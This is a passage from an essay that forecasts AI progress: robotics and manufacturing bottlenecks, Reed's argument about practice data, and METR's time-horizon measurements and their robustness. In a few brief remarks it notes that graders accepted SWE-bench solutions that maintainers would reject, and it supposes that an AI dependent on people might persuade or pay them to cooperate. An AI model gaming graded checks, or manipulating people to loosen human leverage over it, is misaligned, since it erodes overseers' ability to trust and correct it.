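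Binder agrees with Cotra and cites remote-controlled machines as evidence. People have used mechanical arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. These machines had no intelligence of their own, so their bodies must have been good enough for skilled work. Amputees have also farmed and welded with a split hook, a pair of rigid, cable-operated fingers with no sense of touch.

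This is good evidence that crude hands can do a lot when a good brain controls them, but not that they can do it cheaply. Binder himself says that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present. Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, so if its body were good enough for ordinary warehouse work, a company could hire someone in a low-wage country to operate it remotely. Companies have mostly reserved remote operation for dangerous places and data collection, which suggests that the machines are still too slow, clumsy or fragile to compete with a person on the spot.

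Lee worries about robots' fragility at least as much as about their hands. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on one charge and need repairs after a few days. When he wrote about Starship's wheeled robots, which deliver food at four miles an hour, they seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but the robots were still not everywhere, although he knew of no hardware breakthrough they still needed. He suspects that repairs, human support and thin profits held them back.

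AI might get around some of these weaknesses by changing the work. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines with bigger knobs. Binder would mount tools directly on robot arms. *Toward deep automation* likewise argues that machines making more machines need not involve hordes of humanoid robots. But Lee also concludes that if a robot bolted to the floor can do 99% of a job, the cheapest way to get the last 1% done may be to keep employing a person, so automation could go very far while AI still depended on people.

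The hardware loop requires much less than self-sufficiency. It can run while millions of people still work in it, provided they do not slow it down too much. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people. That number could stay high during an intelligence explosion, so computing power could grow very quickly even if Lee is right about self-sufficiency.

### How many robots there are

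Factories already use about five million industrial robots, most of them arms that repeat a programmed movement. Companies installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to press releases from the International Federation of Robotics. This growth is steady but far from explosive. Manufacturing still has only 152 robots for every 10,000 employees.

There are far fewer humanoid robots, but their number is growing much faster. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100, while *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites a Chinese industry body's report of more than 40,000 from China alone. These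 sources may be counting different kinds of machine, and the twofold gap is a reason not to read much into any one number.

Most of these robots do not work in factories. By Counterpoint's figures, more than 60% went into entertainment, research and producing training data, 13% into manufacturing and 5% into warehouses. Manufacturing and warehouses together took about 4,000 robots. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70%, but "commercial" can include a lot of entertainment. *China says 100,000 humanoid robots will march off production lines this year* (The Wire China, 2026) predicts that finding customers will be harder than building the machines. In *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, Li (2026) similarly thinks the next test is whether the robots can work reliably and cheaply enough to justify making so many.

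Suppose production keeps doubling anyway. Lee talks about 100 million to a billion robots as the number needed to replace people, and Counterpoint expects companies to ship about 50,000 humanoids in 2026. One hundred million is 2,000 times as many, and

50,000 × 2¹¹ = 102.4 million,

so annual production has to double 11 times to reach that level. At one doubling a year, this would happen in 2037. The workforce would get there slightly sooner, because robots built in earlier years would still be working. If none of them wore out, the total built since the start of 2026 would pass 100 million in 2036 and a billion in 2040.

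These dates depend heavily on the growth rate. Counterpoint expects robot shipments in 2026 to be 3.1 times those of 2025. If that pace continued, the total would pass 100 million in 2033. The dates depend less on how many robots are needed. Cotra speaks of millions of bodies to sustain an AI civilisation of reasonable size, and at one doubling a year the total would reach five million in 2032. At that rate, being wrong by a factor of ten about the number needed would change the date by only three or four years.

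Wear could matter much more. Lee imagines a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow fails. If owners had to replace such robots instead of repairing them, keeping 100 million at work would take 5.2 billion new ones a year, and today's output would have to double nearly 17 times to reach that. If robots lasted five years, wear would cause hardly any delay, since most robots in a workforce that doubles every year are less than two years old.

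A determined effort could also skip some of the doublings. The world's car industry makes around 90 million vehicles a year, and Binder notes that a humanoid uses much the same kinds of parts as a car. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo expects superintelligent AI to convert car factories and create a robot economy within months. Factories have switched products quickly in wartime, but to products that engineers already knew how to build and use. AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker, told Global Times that building a prototype, designing a product for mass production, and setting up supply chains and maintenance are "entirely separate challenges" (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026). A timeline of months seems too optimistic unless the robot's design is finished before the conversion begins.

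### How long would robotics resist superhuman researchers?

All these projections assume ordinary engineers. An AI that was much better than any person at AI research would presumably work on robotics too, and it could attack the problem in several ways:

- It could look for algorithms that learn physical skills from less data. People learn to drive or use a new tool with little practice, so such algorithms are possible.
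- It could write better simulators, especially of the contact and touch that hands depend on.
- It could design bodies that are easier to control and tasks that demand less dexterity.
- It could run many robots remotely from a data centre, so that the machines themselves would not need powerful computers.

Cotra also thinks a superintelligent AI might do without conventional robots by directing people in laboratories to develop tiny, self-replicating, partly biological machines. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably figure something out, but thinks a new kind of technology might take decades. He points out that living hands heal when cut, and that nobody knows how to build a machine that matches a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch, even though aeroplanes outperform birds in many respects.

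Superhuman researchers would still have to wait for some physical tests. They could do a century's worth of thinking about a new finger joint in an afternoon, but somebody would have to make the joint and bend it until it broke. Running many tests at once would shorten only some of this waiting. Testing ten thousand robot hands for a month provides more than 800 years of combined use, which is enough to find common faults, but it can't show directly that a seal will survive five years of heat and dust. Engineers speed up such endurance tests by adding heat or load, but they then have to assume that parts fail in the same way under gentler conditions.

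Robots can mostly collect data in parallel. If the 50,000 humanoids expected in 2026 all worked 20 hours a day, they would record Goldberg's 100,000 years of experience in about two years and five months. An AI company convinced that it was close to success could pay for this practice even before the robots were useful. A better learning algorithm would also reduce the experience needed, perhaps by a very large factor.

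AI will therefore probably solve the control problem fairly soon after AI research becomes superhuman, perhaps within a few years. Durable hardware and mass production seem likely to take longer, because testing and building factories depend less on intelligence. If Binder and Cotra are right that existing robot bodies are nearly good enough, manufacturing would cause most of the delay. If Lee is right, AI would have to solve the hardware problems before large-scale manufacturing was worthwhile, so the two delays would add up.

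### The Goodhart Singularity

Tom Reed makes a broader case for a long delay, which applies to running a company or fighting a war as well as to robotics. His title in Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. He grants that AI may automate AI research. He denies that this would quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything, for the following reasons:

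1. Becoming skilled at almost anything takes practice.
2. For most tasks, AI companies have nothing suitable for a model to practise on. The web is full of advice about negotiating, but has few records of each step in real negotiations.
3. Learning more from each example would not help, because for many tasks there are no examples at all.
4. Simulation would not help either. Researchers can't tell whether a simulation of a task is any good if they don't yet understand the task, and some information does not exist until people act. Nobody can know what customers will pay for a new product before it is offered to them.
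5. AI must therefore learn most skills by working in the real economy, which is slow and expensive.

On this view, an AI confined to a data centre would improve its test scores without getting much better at anything outside. Reed's best evidence comes from SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems. The people who maintain the software would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted. If scores are this unreliable in programming, where checking is relatively easy, they could be much less reliable in business or politics.

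His argument also fits how companies currently improve their models. He cites an account by Mechanize, a firm that builds practice tasks for AI, in which an engineer spends about a week on each task to fix one observed weakness. If models acquire skills one at a time, that would explain why models that can prove famous theorems are poor at running a shop.

The third step is the weakest. Having no examples of a job at the start doesn't imply that AI would need millions later. A person starting a new job has no examples of it either, but learns it in weeks or months by drawing on what they learned elsewhere. Similarly, Physical Intelligence's robots managed half of a set of unfamiliar household tasks after a few hours of data on each, because they had already practised many others. An AI that learns more from each attempt needs less contact with the real world. Reed's argument shows that AI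 would need some contact, but a few weeks of it would cause little delay.

Reed anticipates part of this reply, doubting that AI researchers could develop a much better learning algorithm without a varied set of real problems to test it on. That is a fair worry, but they would have every existing game, program, mathematical problem and robot recording, and could hold some back to check whether a new algorithm learned unfamiliar tasks faster. GPT-6.2 Astra's success at the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that such tests can lead to real progress. It is uncertain whether an algorithm that learns games quickly would also learn plumbing quickly.

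The fourth step applies much better to markets than to physical skills. A product's sales depend on the preferences of millions of people, which no simulator contains, while tightening a bolt depends on physics, which is the same in every factory and doesn't change when a competitor reacts. A robot's failure is also usually obvious within seconds. Simulators still get friction and touch wrong, but they have improved, and real practice can correct their errors. Of the skills Reed discusses, physical ones may be among the easier to learn with a modest amount of real experience.

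He is also only partly right about serial time. A thousand copies of an AI can do a thousand jobs at once and pool what they learn, which no human apprentice can do. This greatly shortens the wait when each attempt is quick, but helps much less when a single attempt takes years, as with a drug trial or a presidency. The isolated data centre is also a worst case, because AI companies already sell their models to businesses and can learn from how customers use them.

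### Superhuman at research, but not at everything

Binder and Reed seem to disagree because they assume different kinds of AI. Binder assumes an AI that can do every job a person can do remotely. Some of those jobs, such as mechanical engineering and animation, require spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects move, so he infers that the same AI could control a robot. Reed assumes only that AI has automated AI research. Such an AI might write excellent training code but be bad at predicting how a pipe behaves when someone bends it, and then Binder's inference would not yet apply.

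An intelligence explosion could begin with the narrower kind, while people still built data centres and did the plumbing. AI's superiority would then spread to other fields at different speeds, depending on how much real experience each required. For a time, people might live alongside AI that was far better than them at research but still relied on them to replace its broken parts. This would give them some power over it, although less than they might expect if it could persuade or pay enough of them to cooperate.

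The length of that period depends on how well AI researchers could manage robotics as a whole. Getting from a new design for a hand to ten million reliable robots would take many months at least, with failed tests, late suppliers and changes of plan. Forecasts of a short delay assume that AI could manage such a project, which Erdil expects to be hard for machines.

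## What do rising time horizons say about the bottleneck explanation?

AI's trouble with long projects may also help explain why it has taken years to pass through the range of human ability, which some forecasters expected it to do very quickly.

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that the range of human intelligence is narrow. He thought the brains of a "village idiot" and Albert Einstein share a design and differ only in details, so the two men would be almost side by side on a scale that included mice and chimpanzees, even though people tend to picture them at opposite ends. A steadily improving AI would therefore seem stupid for a long time and then overtake everyone within a short period.

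AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of AI progress, found that chess programs took about half a century to go from the level of a human beginner to beating the world champion. Image recognition was much quicker, taking about three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. On many tasks, the range of human ability looks wide even though human brains are so alike.

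In 2017, the blogger Scott Alexander considered three ways to reconcile these findings with Yudkowsky's argument. Brains of the same design might perform very differently if some carry more harmful mutations than others. Evolution might have equipped people so poorly for chess that small differences between brains become large differences in play. Erdil later made a similar argument. Or the range of human ability might be narrow for general intelligence but wide for particular skills.

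Language models raised the question again, because a single system now attempts nearly everything that people do at a desk. In a 2025 exchange, Yudkowsky conceded that he had underestimated the distance from village idiot to Einstein. He also noted that AI had crossed it in about five years, less than 7% of the field's 75-year history. That is short compared with the previous seven decades, but for a long stretch of that time researchers had very little computing power. Five years is also long enough for companies and governments to see what is happening and respond, which they could not have done in weeks.

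### Crossing the range one ability at a time

One proposed explanation is that AI passed most people in some skills while it still lacked others, most importantly the ability to complete long tasks. A person of ordinary ability can hold an office job because they are at least passable at every skill it requires. GPT-4, released in 2023, knew far more facts than a person like that, but it had only a 50% chance of completing a software task that takes an engineer about four minutes.

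Suppose AI takes only two years to cross the human range in any one ability. It enters that range in factual knowledge in 2019, in coding in 2022 and in long projects in 2025 (these dates are invented). It would then surpass people in all three by 2027, eight years after it entered the range in the first. Yudkowsky could therefore be right that AI crosses the human range quickly in each ability, but wrong that it does so across all of them together.

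If long-horizon competence is the missing ability, AI should become much more useful once it can finish long projects, because it already has the other skills it needs. How soon that happens depends on whether AI reaches a project length it can't get past without a new idea, or keeps improving with practice, as simulated robots did at walking. METR's measurements of time horizons are the best available evidence on this.

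### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts by measuring how long tasks take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and used more than 800 timed attempts by skilled professionals, totalling 2,529 hours. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, take seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing stock trades run 30 times as fast.

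METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it. If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For a minority of tasks, the researchers had no usable timings and estimated the length themselves.

Each AI agent then attempts each task about eight times, and METR records every attempt as a success or a failure. Agents usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so the researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the results:

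*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *P* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is how long the task takes a human, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithms cancel and *P* is 50%. Each doubling of *t* multiplies the odds of success by exp(−β), which is about 0.55 if β is 0.6.

Take an agent with a 40-hour horizon and a β of 0.6. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, so

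0.6 × (log₂ 40 − log₂ *t*) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39,

which makes the difference between the logarithms about 2.3. The task must therefore be shorter than 40 hours by a factor of 2^2.3, or about five. The agent's 80% horizon is about eight hours. The same calculation gives its horizon at other success rates:

| Chance of success | Length of task in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | 8 hours |
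| 95% | 80 minutes |
| 99% | 12 minutes |

The step from 50% to 80% is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were a sixth to a quarter as long as their 50% horizons. METR does not have enough tasks to measure very high success rates with confidence, so the last two rows show only what the formula implies.

METR (2026) describes an agent's time horizon as the amount of serial human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate. An agent with a 40-hour horizon does not work for 40 hours, because agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. They often write a program in one go where a person would write, test and rewrite it.

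The people whose times METR uses also know less about the work than an employee would. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If those ratios held for longer tasks, an experienced insider might finish a task that METR rates at 40 hours in two to eight hours. An agent that can do a newcomer's week of work is very useful, but someone who knows the project would still get more done in that week.

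### From two seconds to a working week

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the longest horizon among leading models had doubled every 207 days, or roughly seven months, since 2019. Their 95% confidence interval ran from 166 to 240 days. Later measurements extended the record:

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 (2023) | About 4 minutes |
| o3 (2025) | About 2 hours |
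| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | About one working week |

If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has doubled about 16 times since GPT-2. Growth has been faster in recent years. METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January and found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of the measured speed-up comes from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for the newest models.

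By then METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. Its suite contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people had completed timed runs on only five of them. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are few failures to show the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

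*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's replacement suite on 20 November. It includes much longer tasks, though Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old rate of one doubling every seven months.

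The new doubling time is about 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days METR gave in January for the period since 2024. The two figures come from different tasks and models, so the difference does not show that progress slowed during 2026, but it does make it premature to claim that growth is still accelerating. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that growth would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a large share of spending on computing power. The November figure shows no return to seven-month doublings, but the forecast covers another year.

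### Two forecasts for the end of 2026

Cotra made her forecast on 14 January, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because growth seemed to have sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours.

By early March, Cotra considered this forecast much too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she did not take Opus 4.6's estimated 12-hour horizon literally, but the underlying results impressed her. Of the 19 software engineering tasks that took people more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. With ten months left in the year, she no longer thought it plausible that agents would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess was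 a horizon of over 100 hours.

A 40-hour horizon lies between her two forecasts of 24 and 100 hours, at the top of the range she gave in January. Both forecasts were off by only a few months. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow from 24 to 40 hours in less than three months and from 40 to 100 hours in about five. At that rate, which is about tenfold a year, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two or three is only a few months early or late. OpenAI has also released a stronger model since GPT-6 Astra, so her second forecast may turn out closer than it looks.

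Cotra also gave about a 10% chance that AI would take over all AI R&D by the end of 2026. She thought this would require a surprising amount of progress in research judgement and creativity, and she could not predict from any trend in time horizons how soon that progress would come.

### How firm are the numbers?

METR's formula assumes that difficulty for AI rises by the same amount whenever the human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. On all 12 of their measures, the curve was better than the line at predicting results on tasks they had left out of the fitting.

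Tasks barely got harder for AI as their length rose from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Correcting for this matters most for GPT-4-era systems, whose horizons fell in that range. For the strongest systems, the old and new methods give almost the same results.

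Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They calculated a general ability score for each system from its results on all the tasks. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore measure overall skill at software tasks better than it measures the exact length of task an AI can complete.

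This makes it harder to use horizons to test the bottleneck explanation. If one score can summarise how well an AI does at both short and long tasks, horizons could rise because of better coding and reasoning, without any separate improvement in staying on course. A longer horizon is therefore not by itself evidence that AI has become more persistent. But the match does not rule out that persistence is a separate skill, since Nguyen and Fithian assumed from the start that one number per AI was enough.

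METR also treats the time people take on each task as exact, though it may rest on a few attempts or on an estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

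The trend holds despite such errors because they affect all models in roughly the same way. If METR overstated the length of every task by half, every horizon would be 50% too long, but the time between doublings would not change. An error that grows with task length could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest engineers. If METR did, the long tasks would have taken an average professional longer than it recorded, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows.

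The evidence that time horizons are growing rapidly is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular model's horizon. GPT-6 Astra's horizon might be 20 hours or 90 hours, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would still be about right.

### Is there a barrier at long tasks?

If AI could not stay on course beyond some fixed length of task, its time horizon would rise towards that length and then flatten. Successive doublings might take four months, then eight, then years. METR has looked for this slowdown and says it has seen no evidence of it. The new task suite matters here because the old one could have produced a false plateau by containing too few tasks long enough for the best models to fail.

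The lack of a plateau counts against a barrier at an hour, a day or a few days of human work, at least for software that a computer can check. It tells us less about longer projects, because growth towards a ceiling can look exponential until the ceiling is close. If AI keeps to the current pace, it will reach longer tasks fairly soon:

| Length of task | Doublings needed from 40 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
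|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |

Kwa and colleagues projected in 2025 that AI would reach a one-month time horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the current rate it would get there in mid-2027, so any barrier at that length should become visible within a year.

Models also often get the same result each time they attempt a task. If small slips piled up at random, as in the earlier example of a robot folding laundry in 20 steps, an agent would succeed on some runs of a task and fail on others. But METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of all sets of repeated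 runs had the same result every time, compared with the roughly 60% that METR's formula would have predicted if the runs had been independent.

An agent that fails a task usually fails it again. It may lack a skill or piece of knowledge that the task requires, though it could also lose track of what it is doing at the same point each time. If it lacks skills or knowledge, the apparent barrier at long tasks consists of many small gaps. Longer tasks are more likely to contain at least one of these gaps, and developers can close them one by one.

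Kwa and colleagues also read records of failed runs. In 12 of its 31 failures, a GPT-4 model from late 2023 repeated an action that wasn't working. The later model o1 did this in only 2 of 32. Models had evidently become much better at noticing and correcting mistakes, which is a large part of being able to complete long tasks. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for the GPT-4 model. The samples are small and o1's failures came on harder tasks, so we can't conclude from these counts that o1 was less persistent.

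METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and AI has improved at them extremely fast. Cotra also gives the examples of a web browser and a C compiler, which agents had written by February and which would take a person weeks or months. Both had very precise specifications, and Cotra thought agents already had time horizons of more than 100 hours on such tasks. All this fits the feedback explanation of Moravec's paradox better than the evolutionary one, under which automatic scoring should have helped much less.

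One objection is that these tasks never required much persistence from the AI. If an agent takes only a few hours and far fewer steps to finish a task that takes a person 40 hours, it has fewer chances to go off course. That weakens the case that AI can stay on course for a week as well as people can. The objection matters less for an intelligence explosion, because AI that does AI research needs to finish the work, however little persistence that takes.

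Naam (2026) presents a more serious challenge in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. If OpenAI timed tasks by the pace of employees who knew the work well, the 5- to 18-fold difference in pace between METR's contractors and its staff could account for much of its gap. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied, and a constant difference in pace can't explain slower growth. Four months of data is too little to prove a plateau, but the slowdown is a reason to watch such data.

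### Do very long tasks exist?

Cotra doubts that time horizons still make sense for tasks longer than a few weeks. Several people couldn't usefully split the work of fixing one bug, because each step depends on the one before. They could split an eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, but the parts would keep affecting one another. A month-long software project divides much more easily, and a company would never give a project of several years to one person. She compares such projects to a school test with a hundred sums, which takes a long time but consists of a hundred short tasks.

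METR tries to exclude work that can be split into separate short tasks. It would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complicated system in which each fix reveals a new fault. Tasks that can't be divided are harder to find at longer lengths, although a mathematician's year of work on a single conjecture may be one.

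If nearly all long projects consist of shorter ones, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size. Some copies would plan and assign the work, others would carry it out, and all would keep careful records. Horizons would then rise sharply without a comparable jump in ability. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason for the relationship between human time and difficulty to stay the same beyond the 30 hours covered by METR's old suite. If difficulty again rose little with task length, horizons would grow faster. If it rose steeply, they would grow more slowly even if AI kept improving at the same rate.

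Cotra expects that dividing long projects into smaller pieces will only partly work. People benefit from understanding a whole project in ways that their written plans don't capture, and she guesses that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself take two months. But AI agents are cheap and patient enough to write far more plans and records than a human team would. The hard part of a long project may therefore be planning it, and AI would then need to master a much shorter task than the whole project.

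This also changes what the bottleneck explanation predicts, because long-horizon competence can arrive gradually while people fill in for it between tasks. Someone supervising an agent with a four-minute horizon would have to divide a project worth 2,000 hours of human work into about 30,000 pieces, which would be hopeless. With eight-hour pieces there would be 250, and an agent with a 40-hour horizon would succeed at about 80% of them on the first try. The supervisor's share of the work shrinks steadily as horizons grow, so AI should become more useful over several years instead of suddenly when it can first run a whole project. That matches the past few years better than a sharp jump would.

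### Growing fast and arriving last

Long-horizon competence may still be the bottleneck even though time horizons are growing rapidly. The formula for when the loop can start uses the date on which AI reaches the level the loop requires, and that date depends on both how far AI is from that level and how fast it is improving.

Suppose the loop needs an AI that can complete year-long projects 80% of the time, and that these projects can't be divided into smaller tasks. With β at 0.6, the AI's 50% horizon would have to be about 10,000 hours, which is almost eight doublings from 40 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about two years and five months. Suppose also that the AI's research judgement doubles only once a year by some measure, but needs just one more doubling. Judgement would then reach the required level in a year, before long-horizon competence does, even though judgement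 grows more slowly.

The required success rate matters as much as the length of the project. If each project had to succeed 99% of the time, the same calculation would give about four years. Research can tolerate more failure than this because a laboratory can run several attempts and keep the best one, provided someone can tell which is best. Reliable checking could therefore bring the date forward by years.

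Judgement could also be the real obstacle without showing up in METR's main trend. That trend covers tasks that a computer can score, and we can't tell from rapid progress on those tasks when AI's judgement will be good enough.

The trend also doesn't test physical skill. Every task in METR's suite takes place on a computer, so an AI's horizon could reach a year without robots learning any new physical skills. Nguyen and Fithian want a similar measure for robotics, but they warn that human time may be the wrong scale. METR found that human time was a poor guide to AI's success even at understanding videos. It could be a worse guide for robots, because many of the movements they find hardest take people only a moment. A person can turn a sock the right way out in a few seconds but needs more than two hours to run a half-marathon. Yet robots beat the human half-marathon record while turning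 a sock the right way out was still a research problem.

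## Which skills do the time-horizon measurements leave out?

METR's main chart covers computer work that a program can score. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compares nine existing benchmarks, on subjects from mathematics contests to self-driving, to see whether AI was improving as quickly at other things. Many of these benchmarks publish only an overall score. For those, METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as in its own tests, then calculated which horizon would produce the published score. When METR tried this method on its own tasks, the estimates were usually within 25% of those from the full data.

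| Kind of work | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's system) | Not comparable | About 20 months |

The horizons are long out of date, but the differences in growth rate are still informative. Closing a fiftyfold gap takes about 5.6 doublings. That takes under two years for an ability that doubles every four months, but more than nine years at Tesla's rate of about 0.6 doublings a year.

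By the time another ability reaches today's software horizon, software horizons will have grown further. If the horizons for computer use and software both double every four months, computer use stays about two years behind for as long as the trend lasts. If the loop needed both abilities at the same level, computer use would delay it by about two years. An ability that improved at Tesla's rate would fall further behind, with the ratio between software's horizon and its own growing about fivefold each year.

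### Using a screen

Clicking the right button on a screen is the closest that software tasks come to hand-eye coordination. People do it without thinking, and AI was bad at it. METR put the time horizon for computer-use tasks in March 2025 at about a fiftieth of the horizon for software tasks, or roughly two minutes. OSWorld, the paper that introduced one of the benchmarks behind that estimate, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Clicking may not be the whole explanation, because models also did poorly on WebArena, where they could read a web page's code instead of looking at a picture of it.

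Newer models are much better at finding things on a screen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests this skill, compared with 76.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If a job took 20 clicks of that difficulty and allowed no retries, the older model would finish it about 0.5% of the time and the newer one 22%. A moderate gain in accuracy can therefore greatly lengthen the jobs a model can finish.

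On OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The benchmark gives credit for partly finished tasks, so these scores don't give a time horizon and can't confirm a four-month doubling. But they show that AI can now do useful work through a screen for much longer than two minutes.

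AI started far behind at computer use, as Moravec's paradox would predict, but then improved about as fast as it did at mathematics. Skills that are easy for people therefore don't always improve slowly in machines. Computer use is easy to practice at scale because developers can run thousands of virtual computers at once and check results such as whether a file ended up in the right folder.

### Why Tesla's cars are weak evidence about robots

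METR measured Tesla's system by the average time between failures, since a drive has no natural length. If failures come at random, the chance of completing a drive of length *t* without one is

*P* = exp(−*t*/*m*),

where *m* is the average time between failures. Suppose a car fails once every ten hours (an invented figure). It completes 95% of half-hour trips, which would be an excellent success rate for a software agent, but someone has to sit behind the wheel the whole time. To complete 99.9% of those trips, it can fail only once every 500 hours. That is another fiftyfold improvement, and at Tesla's rate it would take over nine years.

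Some of the slowness probably comes from the high standard that driving requires. By contrast, a robot that drops one parcel in a hundred may still be worth having. As cars improve, they also make fewer mistakes for engineers to learn from. Over 10,000 hours, cars that fail every 10 hours produce 1,000 failures, while cars that fail every 500 hours produce 20.

Tesla's pace also depended partly on its own choices. Its cars rely on cameras and a small onboard computer, and the company tries to make new software work in cars it has already sold. Other companies' driverless taxis were carrying passengers in 2025, so the technology allowed faster progress than Tesla made.

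Driving also demands very little dexterity. The car's motors turn the wheels precisely, and the hard part is seeing what is on the road and predicting what it will do. At most, driving resembles a household robot crossing a room. Progress in driving is almost no evidence of how fast robots will learn to fold a shirt or fasten a nut. The robots that learned to run 100 metres improved far faster than Tesla's cars did.

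METR did not include robots in its comparison, but it lists RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, among possible future experiments. Average time between failures might suit robots better than task length. A robot would score well by working through a shift without help, which is the test Jonathan Hurst proposed for humanoids, and the score would not depend on how long a person takes to do a task such as turning a sock right side out.

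### Work that no program can score

The most common well-paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and METR points out that the benchmarks barely test the main skills of either. Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are cheap to run and score, which are also the easiest tasks for AI companies to train models on. METR therefore expects real work to be harder for AI than a benchmark in the same field. It could not tell whether AI is a fixed distance behind on real work, which would mean a delay of a year or two, or is also improving at it more slowly, which could mean a delay of decades.

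Kinniment and colleagues' November 2026 update included some tasks that require judgement, including the one in which models designed evaluations that METR's staff did not find useful. In another, according to Newsroom America, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Philosophy has no answer key, so a test like this presumably has to treat some people's ratings as correct. A model could lose points by reasoning badly or by disagreeing with the raters, and a reader could not tell which from the score alone.

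AI has improved even at designing evaluations. METR described the evaluations that models designed a year earlier as "clearly below the bar", and those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". The bar must be fairly low if no design above it was useful to METR's staff. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish, and these two verbal grades can't be turned into a doubling time.

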